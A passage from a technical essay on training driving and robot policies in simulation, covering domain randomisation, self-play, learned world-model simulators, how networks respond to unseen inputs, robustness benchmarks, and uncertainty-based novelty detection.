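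The method also depends on what engineers put into the simulator. *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer* (2021) explains that engineers usually start by building a simulator close to the real environment and calibrating it, so that the random variations will include reality. Akkaya and colleagues added disturbances from random neural networks to represent physical effects they had not modelled. These disturbances help with forces nobody thought of, but they will not produce a new traffic signal.

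Randomised physics has since become part of larger training systems, including the one behind the Tartu policies.

### Searching for dangerous cases

Random settings still produce mostly harmless scenes, so rare-event search changes the simulated traffic to make dangerous moments more frequent. Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, trained simulated drivers to make risky moves around the car under test. Their algorithm removed moments that did not matter for safety from the training data and joined up the rest, so that training focused on the rare events. They then used importance sampling to correct for the extra danger. They reported that this made evaluation 1,000 to 100,000 times faster in tests with a real car on test tracks, surrounded by simulated vehicles.

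A search like this needs a realistic limit on what the other road users may do. A simulated driver can always cause a crash by swerving into the car, but such a crash shows little about how well the car drives. Even ordinary simulated traffic can cause such crashes. In *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025) analysed 187 collisions that their driving policy had in 44,097 scenes from Waymax, a simulator based on recorded traffic. By their count, the simulated vehicles made 55.6% of the collisions unavoidable, for instance by swerving into the policy's car. Another 41.7% came from scenes that began with a collision already under way. The policy was at fault and could have avoided the crash in only five cases.

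Researchers can set the limit by estimating from recordings how often people make each kind of move. The search can then find rare combinations of known behaviour much faster than random sampling. It cannot find a local driving habit that is missing from the recordings, or generate a mattress falling off a lorry if the simulator has no mattresses.

The same principle can speed up training. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues discarded up to 80% of their training samples and kept those in which an action had turned out clearly better or worse than expected.

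### Letting simulated drivers train one another

In self-play, difficult scenes arise without scripting when simulated road users get in one another's way. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues at Apple placed up to 150 road users on each of eight maps, which they stretched, sheared and mirrored at random. One neural network controlled every car, lorry, cyclist and pedestrian. Each road user had its own size, destination and reward weights, so some drove cautiously and a few would drive against the traffic. When controlling a road user, the network received only that road user's weights, so it had to learn to cope with others that behaved unpredictably.

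Training covered 1.6 billion km in under ten days on one machine with eight graphics processors, and used no recordings of human drivers. The simulated drivers learned to merge in traffic jams, resolve gridlocks and turn around in several moves to avoid an accident. In one test, a blocked motorway forced several lanes to merge into one. The drivers in the furthest lane still did not merge reliably after about 3 million km of training, but all of them did after 90 million km.

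Although the policy had never trained on human driving, it beat the best specialised systems on three driving benchmarks, two of which use scenes from real traffic. It also averaged more than 3 million km between incidents in a long simulated test, but the same policy controlled all the traffic in that test, and the researchers had set every driver to prioritise safety and reduced the random disturbances. The figure therefore shows how safely careful copies of one policy drive among each other, and is not comparable with human crash rates.

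Sisask and colleagues later followed a similar approach with models about a tenth of the size. They report driving scores of 29 and 30 on one set of CARLA routes, against 93 for the Apple policy. Larger models made little difference in their early experiments, so size may not be the main reason for the gap. The Apple policy may also have scored higher because it was trained on variants of CARLA's maps, unlike the models from Sisask and colleagues. Its results on real maps are therefore better evidence of generalisation than its CARLA score.

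The Tartu policy also got into standoffs. It would pull out to overtake, meet an oncoming vehicle, and brake. The other vehicle braked too, and neither moved again. A plausible explanation is that the policy had learned to expect other vehicles to respond as a copy of itself would. *SPACeR* (2025) identifies divergence from human behaviour as one of the main obstacles to using self-play policies on real roads.

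Self-play creates traffic, but it does not create the roads. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026) reports how often policies caused collisions after training on different numbers of maps:

| Training maps | At-fault collision rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 42.8% |
| 100 | 28.9% |
| 1,000 | 5.8% |
| 10,000 | 3.2% |
| 50,000 | 3.8% |

These policies used no human driving data. Adding maps greatly reduced at-fault collisions at first, but going from 10,000 to 50,000 maps did not reduce them further. The total collision rate, regardless of fault, still fell slightly, from 9.0% to 7.6%. Adding 30 minutes of human driving data to the 100-map version reduced its at-fault collision rate from 28.9% to 16.8%, so a little outside data can provide something that self-play lacks.

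Simulated drivers can surprise their designers only with actions that the simulator allows. In the Apple simulator, every stationary obstacle is an immobile vehicle. Self-play there could never produce smoke or a hand signal. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues also note that their work leaves out most of perception and that they have not yet transferred the policy to a real car.

### Generating scenes from video

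A world model is a learned model that predicts what a system will observe next, given what it has observed and done. Zidan, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *World Models*, write this as

$$p_\theta(s_{t+1}, o_{t+1}, r_t \mid s_t, a_t)$$

Here $s_t$ summarises the situation at time $t$, $a_t$ is the action, $o_{t+1}$ is the next observation, $r_t$ is the reward, and $\theta$ stands for the model's learned parameters. To use such a model as a simulator, developers give it a starting scene and let the policy choose an action. The model generates the next observation, the policy responds, and the cycle repeats. Developers don't have to write rules for how smoke spreads or a cyclist falls if the training videos contain enough examples.

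In February 2026, the driverless-taxi company Waymo announced a simulator of this kind, the Waymo World Model. It builds on Genie 3, a general-purpose world model that Google DeepMind trained on a large and varied set of videos. Waymo trained Genie 3 further to produce both camera images and lidar data, the laser measurements of distance that its cars use. Engineers can control a simulation by changing the car's actions, rearranging the road and its users, or describing what they want in words.

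Waymo says this lets it explore situations its fleet has never directly observed, such as a tornado, an elephant, a lion, a flooded cul-de-sac with floating furniture, and a pedestrian dressed as a T-rex. Engineers can also replay a recorded drive with a different driving decision, or convert ordinary dashcam video into the camera and lidar data that a Waymo car would have received.

Waymo did not say in the announcement how much this improved its cars' driving. The news site The Decoder noted in *Waymo taps Google Deepmind's Genie 3 to simulate driving scenarios* that Waymo had included no benchmark results or independent evaluation. A convincing test would take two versions of the driving system, only one of which had practised in generated scenes, and compare how they handle real unusual events that neither had trained on. Without that comparison, the demonstrations show that the model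 can generate unusual scenes, such as one with an elephant, but not whether practising in them helps a car handle the real event.

Google DeepMind's *Genie 4*, a newer generator, lets users add characters or change the weather while a simulation is running. It also generates sound and uses the company's Gemini models to interpret prompts and plan sequences of events. In an early robotics experiment, Gemini 4 Argon plans a task and passes the steps to Genie 4 as captions while the scene runs. This could make it easier to simulate a situation that develops in stages, such as a fire that blocks one road and then another.

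Google DeepMind reports no driving results for Genie 4, and several of the limitations it lists matter for driving. Objects and details can change as a simulation gets longer, and the model supports only a few minutes of interaction. Interactions between several independent agents, which make up most traffic, remain difficult to simulate. Legible text often appears only if the prompt includes it, so an unexpected road sign may be unreadable unless someone anticipated its wording and put it in the prompt.

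### Do learned simulators defeat the coverage argument?

Learned simulators weaken the argument that a simulator contains only what its designers put into it. An engineer can ask for an elephant without modelling its shape, its movements or the way its skin reflects light. Adding a situation used to take days of programming and may now take one sentence. A language model could write thousands of such sentences, including many that a person would not have thought of.

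People can only prompt for events that they, or the language model, have already thought of. Even the best video generator would not have fixed the perception system that had trouble with yellow clothing if its developers had never asked for rain or construction sites. Prompts make known gaps much easier to fill, but developers still have to find them.

It is also hard to check that a generated event is realistic. For common events, developers can hold back a real recording, give the model its first few seconds, and compare the generated continuation with what happened. They have no such recording for an event that no car has encountered. They can check parts of it separately, for example by driving a lidar-equipped car past an elephant at a zoo. This would test the generated elephant's appearance, but not how it reacts when a car brakes in front of it. Waymo says that simulations converted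 from real footage are the most realistic, which suggests more caution about scenes generated only from a prompt.

Errors also accumulate, because the model generates each observation partly from its own earlier output. Suppose that an important object has a 0.1% chance of vanishing or changing in any one step, independently of the other steps. At ten steps a second, the chance of at least one such error within a minute is

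$$1 - 0.999^{600} \approx 45\%$$

Real errors are not independent, so this is only an illustration. Zidan and colleagues list compounding prediction errors, transfer to the real world and inconsistent evaluation methods as persistent challenges for world models.

Testing a model in simulation cannot replace testing it on real data. When Akkaya and colleagues trained the vision system for their robot hand without randomisation, its estimate of a cube's orientation was off by 4° in simulation and 129° on real images. With randomisation, the errors were 6.5° and 7.8°. The researchers discovered that the system with the lower error in simulation was the worse one only because they had real images of the cube.

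An unrealistic simulation can also do harm. If cars in generated floods always get through, a policy may learn to drive into deep water. Because it has trained on many simulated floods, its epistemic uncertainty could also be low in a real one. A policy that had never trained on floods might at least detect that the water is unfamiliar.

### Surprises and approximate practice

Defenders of learned simulators can reply that developers do not have to request each event. A prompt for a busy street in a storm might produce an event nobody had in mind, just as self-play produced manoeuvres nobody had scripted. A policy could learn from that event even if the developers never noticed it.

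Undirected generation does not guarantee variety. A generator that accurately reproduces the frequencies in its training videos will rarely produce the events that are rare in them. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) describes conversations between copies of a language model that drift towards the same few patterns whatever the starting topic. Traffic simulators may behave differently, but the example shows that a system can become more repetitive when it generates its own material.

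*Learning to Play Air Hockey with Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) tested whether practice in a world model's randomised imagined sequences could prepare an agent for new opponents, as its researchers expected it might. One agent trained against a single opponent and went on to beat it by an average of 14.5 to 0.1. A second agent, trained with self-play, beat that opponent by less. But the first agent's imagined games had not included the strategies it needed against the second agent, which beat it by an average of 14.3 to 0.7.

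The reward must also be correct for the policy to learn the right behaviour from a surprising scene. If the reward doesn't penalise driving past an officer with a raised palm, the policy may learn to ignore the signal.

Simulated practice does not have to be accurate in every detail. Tobin's networks learned from simulated checkerboard tables and still located real objects to within a couple of centimetres. A generated elephant with the wrong gait may still teach a car to stop for large animals. Learned simulators are therefore promising for the many unusual obstacles that call for the same response. They are harder to rely on when the right action depends on a detail the generator may get wrong, such as the depth of water in a flooded street, which videos rarely show.

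## What do trained models do with a kind of observation they have never seen?

A policy outputs an action for every input it receives, including inputs unlike anything in its training. Neural networks' errors on such inputs often follow a pattern, although Maguire and colleagues describe the predictions as erratic. Many models ignore the new thing or treat it as the most similar thing in their training. Others respond to an irrelevant part of the scene that happened to go with a certain action in training. Robot policies make such mistakes even after fairly small changes to a familiar scene, although the newest ones make far fewer.

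### A cue that never appears in training

Suppose a simple policy sets a car's braking force $b$ from two inputs:

$$b = w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2$$

The input $x_1$ runs from 0 to 1 and measures how close the nearest obstacle is. The input $x_2$ is 1 if an officer is holding up a palm, and 0 otherwise. The learning algorithm starts with random weights $w_1$ and $w_2$. After each example, it changes them slightly to reduce the error $L = \frac{1}{2}(b - b^*)^2$, where $b^*$ is the correct braking force. The size and direction of each change depend on the gradients:

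$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_1} = (b - b^*)\,x_1, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial w_2} = (b - b^*)\,x_2$$

The simulator contains no officers, so $x_2$ is 0 in every example. The gradient for $w_2$ is therefore also 0, however badly the policy brakes, and $w_2$ keeps its random starting value. If the correct braking force in training always equals $x_1$, $w_1$ ends up at 1.

Now an officer raises a palm when $x_1$ is 0.5. If $w_2$ started at 0.3, the car brakes with a force of 0.8. If it started at −0.3, the force is only 0.2, which is less than it would be without the officer. Nothing in the training data favours either response.

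The same policy can handle new values of a familiar input. It may never have trained on $x_1 = 0.55$, but it brakes correctly there because training on other distances has already fixed $w_1$. A model like this one can also handle new combinations of familiar inputs. If training had included a third input, the slope of the road, and varied it, the policy would have learned a weight for it and could add the effects of a slope and a distance that never appeared together in training. This works only if the two effects really do add up.

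Developers often use weight decay, which shrinks every weight a little at each step unless training on the data increases it again. If each step removes 0.1% of the weight, a starting value of 0.3 falls to about 0.00001 after 10,000 steps. The car then brakes with a force of 0.5, as if the officer were not there. Ignoring a new input is more predictable than responding to it randomly, and it is right for most new things a car might detect, such as an unfamiliar billboard, but it is wrong for a signal to stop.

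Real networks are not linear, but *Generalization on the Unseen, Logic Reasoning and Degree Curriculum* (Abbe, Bengio and colleagues, 2023) studies a similar problem with more complicated functions. In one example, every input is 1 or −1 and the correct output is $x_1x_2 + x_1x_3x_4$, but $x_1$ is 1 throughout training. The simpler function $x_2 + x_3x_4$ then fits the training data perfectly, as do infinitely many others. Abbe and colleagues proved that certain simple types of network learn the lowest-degree function that fits the data, roughly the one that multiplies the fewest inputs together. Here that is the simpler function, which ignores $x_1$, so its output stays the same when $x_1$ changes to −1, even though the correct output changes sign. Similarly, an officer who waves cars through a red light reverses the meaning of a signal that the policy has learned.

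A new combination of familiar inputs can cause the same kind of error. Abbe and colleagues also consider a majority vote among three people, where the first two never both vote no in training. The lowest-degree function that fits is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(x_1 + x_2 + 2x_3 - x_1x_3 - x_2x_3)$$

This gives the right result for every vote in training. But if the first two people vote no (−1) and the third votes yes (1), it gives 1, so the motion passes with one yes vote out of three.

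In experiments, transformers, the type of network behind most language models, also tended towards low-degree functions. *Low-Dimension-to-High-Dimension Generalization And Its Implications for Length Generalization* (2024) proves that a lowest-degree fit does not use inputs that never varied in training, and so fails if the correct answer depends on them. However, Abbe and colleagues found that very large learning rates can weaken the tendency towards low-degree functions, and *On the Minimal Degree Bias in Generalization on the Unseen* (2024) gives an example in which it does not hold.

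### Weak signals in deep networks

Deep image networks have no single input for an officer's palm, but they can still ignore what is new. In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) tested image and text models on eight datasets. As the inputs became less like the training data, the models' outputs drifted towards a constant that was close to the best single answer a model could give without any input.

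They explain the drift by what happens inside the network. Each layer multiplies its input by weights that training has fitted to familiar patterns, then adds a constant. An unfamiliar input matches those patterns poorly, so its signal shrinks from layer to layer until the constants largely determine the output.

Whether this default is safe depends on the training data and the error measure. For a policy that learned to imitate drivers by minimising squared error, the best constant answer is the average action. On ordinary roads, this means steering almost straight and holding speed, so a car that fell back on its default in front of a strange obstacle might drive into it. Kang and colleagues did not test driving, and they found exceptions, including images deliberately altered to mislead the network.

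Dietterich and Guyer (2022), in *The Familiarity Hypothesis*, studied which internal features of a network respond to new objects. They trained a network on six classes of image and tested it on those six and four new ones. Images of known classes strongly activated about 10 features on average, while images of new classes strongly activated about 6. In another experiment, they blurred the objects in photographs to find the features that responded to the object rather than its background. For new objects, weaker activation of these features accounted for almost all of the variation in the network's novelty scores. Dietterich and Guyer conclude that such networks mainly detect the absence of familiar features rather than the presence of new ones.

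If they are right, a new cue in an otherwise familiar scene may have very little effect. An officer with a raised palm still has a head, arms and legs, so no familiar feature of a person is missing.

The network may still contain some information about the cue. *COSTARR* (Rabinowitz, Cruz and colleagues, 2025) proposes that small weights suppress features that do not help to tell the known classes apart but would help to tell known classes from unknown ones. Its method recognises unknown objects better by using features from both before and after this suppression.

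### Forced choice and the nearest known class

Many classifiers can only choose among the classes in their training data. Suppose a camera system knows cars, pedestrians and cyclists, and gives a garbage container scores of 2, 0 and −1 for these classes. The usual last step, called softmax, turns scores into probabilities that add up to 1:

$$P(\text{car}) = \frac{e^{2}}{e^{2} + e^{0} + e^{-1}} \approx 84\%$$

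The system cannot output "none of these", so it reports a car. Developers can make it reject low-probability answers, but *Towards Open Set Deep Networks* (2015) found that this helped only somewhat. In this case the probability is fairly high anyway.

New classes that closely resemble known ones are especially difficult. *From Coarse to Fine Grained Open Set Recognition* (2024) uses the term "familiarity trap" for classifiers' tendency to mistake them for familiar classes with high confidence. This is the opposite of the drift towards a default, and probably happens because the new class activates most of the features of the class it resembles.

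A self-driving car can safely mistake a garbage container for a parked car, because it should stop for or drive around either one. It is dangerous, however, for the car to mistake a stop sign held by a construction worker for a fixed one, as in Koopman's example.

### Shortcuts

A model can also fail when everything relevant to the task is familiar, if it has learned to rely on something irrelevant. Researchers call this shortcut learning. It can happen when a relevant factor and an irrelevant one vary together in training, so the model can use either to predict the right action.

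Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, showed this with a real robot arm and π0, a policy already trained on large robot datasets. They trained it further on two sets of demonstrations, one of a first task filmed from camera position A and one of a second task filmed from position B. When they gave the instruction for the second task with the camera at A, the robot carried out the first. The policy had learned to choose its action by the camera position and ignore the instruction.

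They also calculated how strongly such a dataset ties the two factors together. Let $u$ be the relevant factor, such as the instruction, and $v$ the irrelevant one, such as the viewpoint. If the two sets of demonstrations share no instructions or viewpoints, and the factors vary independently within each set, then

$$\bar{I}(u,v) = \frac{4}{C + 4}$$

Here $\bar{I}$ is the normalised mutual information, which is 0 if the factors are unrelated and 1 if each determines the other. $C$ is the total variety, in bits, of instructions and viewpoints within the two sets. With one instruction and one viewpoint per set, $C$ is 0 and $\bar{I}$ is 1. With four equally common instructions and four equally common viewpoints per set, $C$ is 8 and $\bar{I}$ falls to 1/3.

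Adding variety does not help if the irrelevant factors vary with the task. In a simulated experiment, Xing and colleagues increased the number of viewpoints from 2 to 10 but gave each task its own viewpoint, and success on new pairings of task and viewpoint fell to zero. With the real arm, they added demonstrations of a third task from both camera positions, which broke the link between viewpoint and task and raised success on new pairings from 20% to 75%. Someone who wants a simulator to prevent shortcuts therefore has to vary the irrelevant factors independently of the relevant ones, which requires some idea of what the irrelevant factors are.

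### What theory promises about a new environment

In *A theory of learning from different domains* (Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues, 2010), a well-known theorem gives an upper limit on how often a classifier with two possible answers will be wrong in deployment. Apart from a term for sampling error, the limit is

$$\epsilon_T(h) \le \epsilon_S(h) + \tfrac{1}{2}\, d_{\mathcal{H}\Delta\mathcal{H}}(D_S, D_T) + \lambda$$

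The symbols have the following meanings:

- $h$ is the trained classifier, and $\mathcal{H}$ is the set of all classifiers that the learning algorithm could have chosen.
- $D_S$ and $D_T$ are the distributions of inputs in training (the "source") and deployment (the "target"). $\epsilon_S(h)$ and $\epsilon_T(h)$ are the shares of those inputs that $h$ gets wrong.
- $d_{\mathcal{H}\Delta\mathcal{H}}$ measures how different the two distributions are. To find it, take any two classifiers in $\mathcal{H}$ and compare how often they disagree in training with how often they disagree in deployment. The divergence is twice the largest difference that any pair produces, so it lies between 0 and 2.
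- $\lambda$ is the training error plus the deployment error of the classifier in $\mathcal{H}$ for which this sum is smallest. It is large if no single rule works well in both places.

The proof compares $h$ with that best joint classifier, $h^*$. The deployment error of $h$ is at most that of $h^*$ plus the rate at which the two disagree in deployment. This rate exceeds their disagreement rate in training by at most half the divergence, and their disagreement rate in training is at most the sum of their training errors. Combining these inequalities gives the bound.

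Suppose a classifier decides whether to brake, and deployment matches training except that 1% of scenes contain an officer with a raised palm. Two classifiers may agree on everything except these scenes. They then never disagree in training but disagree on 1% of deployment scenes, so half the divergence is 1%. If the training error is 0.5% and $\lambda$ is negligible, the classifier will be wrong in at most 1.5% of deployment scenes. It could still be wrong about every officer without exceeding this bound, because officers appear in only 1% of scenes.

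If we apply the theorem only to the scenes with officers, the two classifiers disagree 0% of the time in training and 100% of the time in deployment. Half the divergence is then 1, so the theorem guarantees only that the error rate will not exceed 100%. The same happens with a whole deployment environment that barely overlaps with training, provided $\mathcal{H}$ is flexible enough to contain such a pair.

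Developers can estimate the divergence without knowing any correct answers by training a classifier to tell training inputs from deployment inputs. They cannot estimate $\lambda$ this way, because it depends on the correct answers in deployment. For example, $\lambda$ is large when the right action depends on a gesture and the policy receives only a list of boxes.

A model can work on unfamiliar observations even when the theorem guarantees almost nothing. A classifier could easily tell the checkerboard tables in Tobin's simulator from photographs of real ones, so a bound of this kind would be nearly empty. The networks trained there still worked on real images. The theorem allows for any pair of classifiers in $\mathcal{H}$, while training selects a particular one, which may have learned a rule that also holds for the new observations.

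### Stress tests of robot policies

Recent tests of vision-language-action models, which control a robot from camera images and a written instruction, show that the learned rule often fails in unfamiliar situations. Many researchers test these models on LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks in which a robot arm moves household objects. *LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) points out that LIBERO's test tasks are almost identical to its training tasks, so a policy can score well by repeating memorised movements.

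*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested ten models, changing one aspect of the tasks at a time. The table gives success rates for three of them.

| What changed | OpenVLA-OFT | π0 | UniVLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 97.1% | 94.2% | 95.2% |
| Camera viewpoint | 59.7% | 15.8% | 4.3% |
| Robot's starting pose | 37.2% | 6.6% | 50.3% |
| Wording of the instruction | 81.5% | 61.0% | 71.8% |
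| Lighting | 85.8% | 79.6% | 59.1% |
| Background textures | 92.4% | 78.5% | 80.0% |
| Image noise | 76.7% | 79.4% | 25.3% |
| Layout of objects | 77.1% | 70.4% | 34.3% |

OpenVLA-OFT has a second camera on the robot's wrist, which probably explains why it performs better when the main camera moves. A version without the wrist camera succeeded in only 16.8% of those trials.

The fairly good results with reworded instructions overstate how well the models follow instructions. OpenVLA-OFT did about as well on one group of tasks when Fei and colleagues removed the instruction altogether. When they asked for a different object in the same scene, such as tomato sauce instead of alphabet soup, success fell almost to zero, and the models tended to go for the original object.

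Zhou and colleagues found similar behaviour. When they replaced a bottle of salad dressing with alphabet soup, the robot picked up the soup after being told to pick up the dressing. When they removed the bottle and put nothing in its place, the robot closed its gripper on empty air. Models that scored above 90% on the standard tasks fell close to zero when objects moved to new positions or the task changed slightly.

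Most of these changes are milder than a new observation type, because they involve familiar objects in new places or from new angles. The models therefore failed in what should be the easier cases. When Fei and colleagues applied two changes at once to OpenVLA-OFT, it did worse than its results on each change alone would suggest. For example, if each change alone left 80% of the original success rate, one would expect both together to leave 64%, but the actual figure would be lower.

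Fei and colleagues also added new objects to the scenes, chosen from 416 kinds. This is the closest their tests come to a new observation type. Five of the models lost little performance, but the added objects were distractions, so ignoring them was correct. The result doesn't show that these models would respond properly to a new object that mattered.

Training on more varied data helped unevenly. Fei and colleagues further trained one version of OpenVLA-OFT on more than 20,000 varied demonstrations, and its total score on their benchmark of 10,030 modified tasks rose from 67.9% to 79.5%. Success on tasks with a changed viewpoint rose from 55.6% to 92.8%, but on tasks with a changed starting pose it rose only from 21.7% to 30.3%. The demonstrations came from the same system that generates the test variations, so these gains are largely evidence that wider coverage works.

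Newer models do much better. *RoboSeed* (2026) reports that the policy ABot-M0, trained only on the standard LIBERO demonstrations, succeeded in 96.75% of the standard tasks and 80.03% of the modified ones. *ΔWAM* (2026) reports that its own policy succeeded in 98.2% of the standard tasks and 87.8% of the modified ones. With changed starting poses it succeeded in 96.2% of tasks, compared with less than 7% for π0 a year earlier, but changed viewpoints and large rearrangements of objects remain difficult for it. The severe failures of 2025 were therefore not a permanent limit of such policies, though this policy still fails about seven times as often on the modified tasks as on the standard ones.

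### Does broad pretraining solve the problem?

Developers often pretrain a model on large and varied data, such as web images or recordings from many robots, before training it on a particular task. Pretraining could solve the problem of the absent cue. Suppose a driving policy starts from a model trained on captioned photographs, some of which show officers raising a palm to stop traffic. Even if the gesture never appears in the driving data, the model already represents it, possibly as similar to a stop sign. If the policy then learns to brake at stop signs, it might also brake for the officer.

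Some of the robot results support this idea. Fei and colleagues found that policies with more diverse training, including π0 and its variant π0-fast, were generally more robust, although π0 did very badly when starting poses changed. In one group of Zhou and colleagues' tasks with moved objects, the newer π0.5 succeeded in 38% of trials, while π0 and OpenVLA never succeeded. The comparison in *ΔWAM* implies a score of 85.7% for π0.5 on the modified tasks, against the 53.6% that Fei and colleagues measured for π0. Zhou and colleagues attribute π0.5's advantage to more diverse training data and a larger architecture, so these results do not isolate the effect of pretraining.

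Other results suggest that pretraining is neither sufficient nor always necessary. The π0 policy that followed the camera position instead of the instruction had been pretrained on large robot datasets, but it still learned this shortcut from two narrow sets of demonstrations. The policy in *ΔWAM* had no large-scale pretraining on robot data and scored 2.1 percentage points higher than π0.5.

An object described as "unseen" may be missing from only part of a pretrained model's training data. The 416 kinds of distracting object were new to the LIBERO demonstrations, but a model that learned from web images may have encountered many of them there. If so, its success shows the value of broad coverage, but is weak evidence that it can handle objects that are new to all of its training. Broad coverage is still useful, because a car that recognises an officer from web photographs is safer than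 one that does not. But developers cannot assume that the same car will cope with a new kind of vehicle or signal invented next year.

Researchers could separate the two explanations by removing every image and description of a category from the pretraining data, retraining the model, and comparing the two versions on that category. This would be expensive for a large model. A cheaper test would use objects designed after the developers collected the data, although these usually share parts with older ones. Either test should include objects that require a response, since a policy can pass a test with distractions by ignoring them. Recognition alone is not enough, because in the tomato sauce test the robots still reached for the soup even though the sauce was already part of the scene.

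## How can high uncertainty reveal a significantly new event?

Training data determine a model's output only in situations similar to those in the data. In other situations, models that fit the data equally well can give different outputs. So if several separately trained models disagree about an input, their training data probably did not cover it.

Suppose developers train five copies of the simple braking policy, and the weight for an officer's raised palm keeps its random starting value in each copy. These values are 0.3, −0.3, 0.1, −0.2 and 0.4. With an obstacle at medium distance and no officer, all five copies brake with a force of 0.5. When an officer raises a palm, the forces are 0.8, 0.2, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.9. Each output looks normal on its own, but the disagreement among the five shows that training did not teach the policy how to respond to the palm.

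*Robustness to Out-of-Distribution Inputs via Task-Aware Generative Uncertainty* (2018), by McAllister, Kahn and colleagues, explains epistemic uncertainty in real networks in much the same way. When a network has few training examples relative to its number of parameters, many parameter settings fit the data, leaving uncertainty about which is correct.

High epistemic uncertainty doesn't prove that an event is new, because models can disagree about a situation that was only rare in training. They can also agree about a new event. For example, weight decay would shrink the palm weight in all five copies to almost zero, so every copy would ignore the officer.

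### Separating disagreement from ordinary doubt

A policy can be uncertain even in a familiar situation. When a traffic light turns amber, some drivers brake and others drive on, so a model that imitates them may output a 50% probability of braking no matter how much data it is trained on. This is called aleatoric uncertainty, and a novelty detector should ignore it.

Entropy measures how uncertain a prediction is. For a probability $p$ of braking, it is

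$$H(p) = -p \ln p - (1-p)\ln(1-p)$$

This is 0 when the model is certain and reaches its maximum of 0.693 nats, the unit of entropy for natural logarithms, when $p$ is 0.5. For an ensemble of $M$ models with probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_M$ and average $\bar{p}$, the total uncertainty splits into two parts:

$$H(\bar{p}) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} H(p_m) + I$$

The first part is the average entropy of the individual models, which estimates aleatoric uncertainty. The second part, the mutual information $I$, measures how much we would learn, on average, about whether to brake by finding out which model is right. If all the models give the same output, we would learn nothing, so $I$ is 0.

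| Probability of braking from each of five models | Total entropy | Average entropy of the models | Disagreement ($I$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95, 0.95, 0.95, 0.95, 0.95 | 0.199 | 0.199 | 0 |
| 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 |
| 0.95, 0.05, 0.9, 0.1, 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.348 | 0.345 |

In the last row, the probabilities average 0.5, so the total entropy is 0.693, as in the row above. A single model's entropy is 0.199 at a probability of 0.95 or 0.05, 0.325 at 0.9 or 0.1, and 0.693 at 0.5. The five models' entropies average 0.348, so disagreement between them accounts for the remaining 0.345. A detector that used total entropy would treat the last two rows alike and raise an alarm at amber lights, while one that used $I$ would respond only to the last row.

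Many models predict a quantity instead of a probability, and variance then splits in a similar way:

$$\text{total variance} = \text{average variance within the models} + \text{variance of the models' means}$$

Suppose five models predict how far away the next car will be in one second. If each predicts 20 metres with a standard deviation of 3 metres, the total variance is 9, and none of it comes from disagreement between the models. If they predict 16, 18, 20, 22 and 24 metres, each with a standard deviation of 1 metre, the total variance is again 9, but 8 of it comes from disagreement.

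### Ensemble disagreement

A detector based on disagreement works as follows:

1. Train an ensemble, starting each model from different random weights. Often each model also gets its own random sample of the training data.
2. During deployment, give every model the same input.
3. Calculate their disagreement, for example as $I$ or as the variance of their means.
4. Raise an alarm if the disagreement is above a threshold.

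The score is available before the car acts, so the car can still slow down or ask for help. It also measures disagreement about the model's own task. If all five models brake for a strange object, the disagreement is low, and no alarm is needed as long as braking is right. The main drawback is that running five models takes about five times as much computing as running one.

### Reconstruction error

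An autoencoder is a network that learns to compress an input and then rebuild it. McAllister and colleagues used one that reduces a small colour image from 6,912 numbers to 32. Those 32 numbers are enough to rebuild a familiar image only because familiar images have a lot in common. If every corridor in a building has white walls, for example, the 32 numbers don't have to include the colour of the walls.

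*Improving Reconstruction Autoencoder Out-of-distribution Detection with Mahalanobis Distance* (2018) explains how an autoencoder can reveal an unfamiliar image. The autoencoder has learned to compress only the kinds of images in its training data, so it should rebuild other images badly. The novelty score is the difference between the original image and the rebuilt one, such as the average squared difference between their pixels, and a high score raises an alarm.

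Richter and Roy (2017), in *Safe Visual Navigation via Deep Learning and Novelty Detection*, used an autoencoder to detect novel images and so decide when a camera-guided robot should rely on its neural network. If an image was novel, the robot switched to a safe behaviour that did not depend on the network. In familiar types of environment, it could use the network and drive 50% faster than a safe baseline policy. Richter and Roy preferred an autoencoder because they doubted that ensembles and similar methods estimate uncertainty accurately for inputs very different from the training data.

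An autoencoder needs no labels and no copies of the policy, but its score describes the image rather than the decision. A picture on the wall can produce a large error even though it does not affect where the robot should drive.

### Distance in feature space

A third kind of detector measures how far an input lies from the training data. Comparing raw images works poorly because moving a camera slightly changes nearly every pixel. Engineers therefore often compare features, which are the outputs of one of a network's inner layers. They record the features of the training images, and the detector then computes the features of each new image and raises an alarm if they are too far from the recorded ones.

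The Mahalanobis distance takes account of how much each feature normally varies and which features vary together:

$$D(x) = \sqrt{(x-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (x-\mu)}$$

Here $x$ is the list of features for the new input, $\mu$ is their average in training, and $\Sigma$ is the matrix of their variances and covariances. Suppose two features each have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and usually rise and fall together, with a correlation of 0.9. An input of (1.5, 1.5) then has a distance of about 1.5, while an input of (1.5, −1.5) has a distance of about 6.7, although each value is ordinary on its own. This distance can detect some new combinations of familiar parts.

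Another option is to measure the distance to the most similar training examples. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning Agents with Probabilistic Dynamics Models* (Haider, Roscher and colleagues, 2023) tested this on four simulated control tasks. Partway through each run, the researchers made a change, such as increasing the robot's mass, altering its actions or pushing on one of its limbs. They used the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a random moment after the change scores higher than a random moment before it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

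After severe changes, the nearest-neighbour detector reached an AUC of 0.92 in a task with a running robot but only 0.49 in CartPole. Haider and colleagues attribute the CartPole result to the cart's first movements. In each run, the cart moves briefly and then stays in a stable position. Those first movements are normal but rare in the data, so detectors based on distance or density scored them as more unusual than the disturbance, which was new.

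### Comparing predictions with what happens

None of these detectors would recognise black ice from a camera image. A detector that compares the predicted result of an action with the actual result can recognise it, but only after the car has acted.

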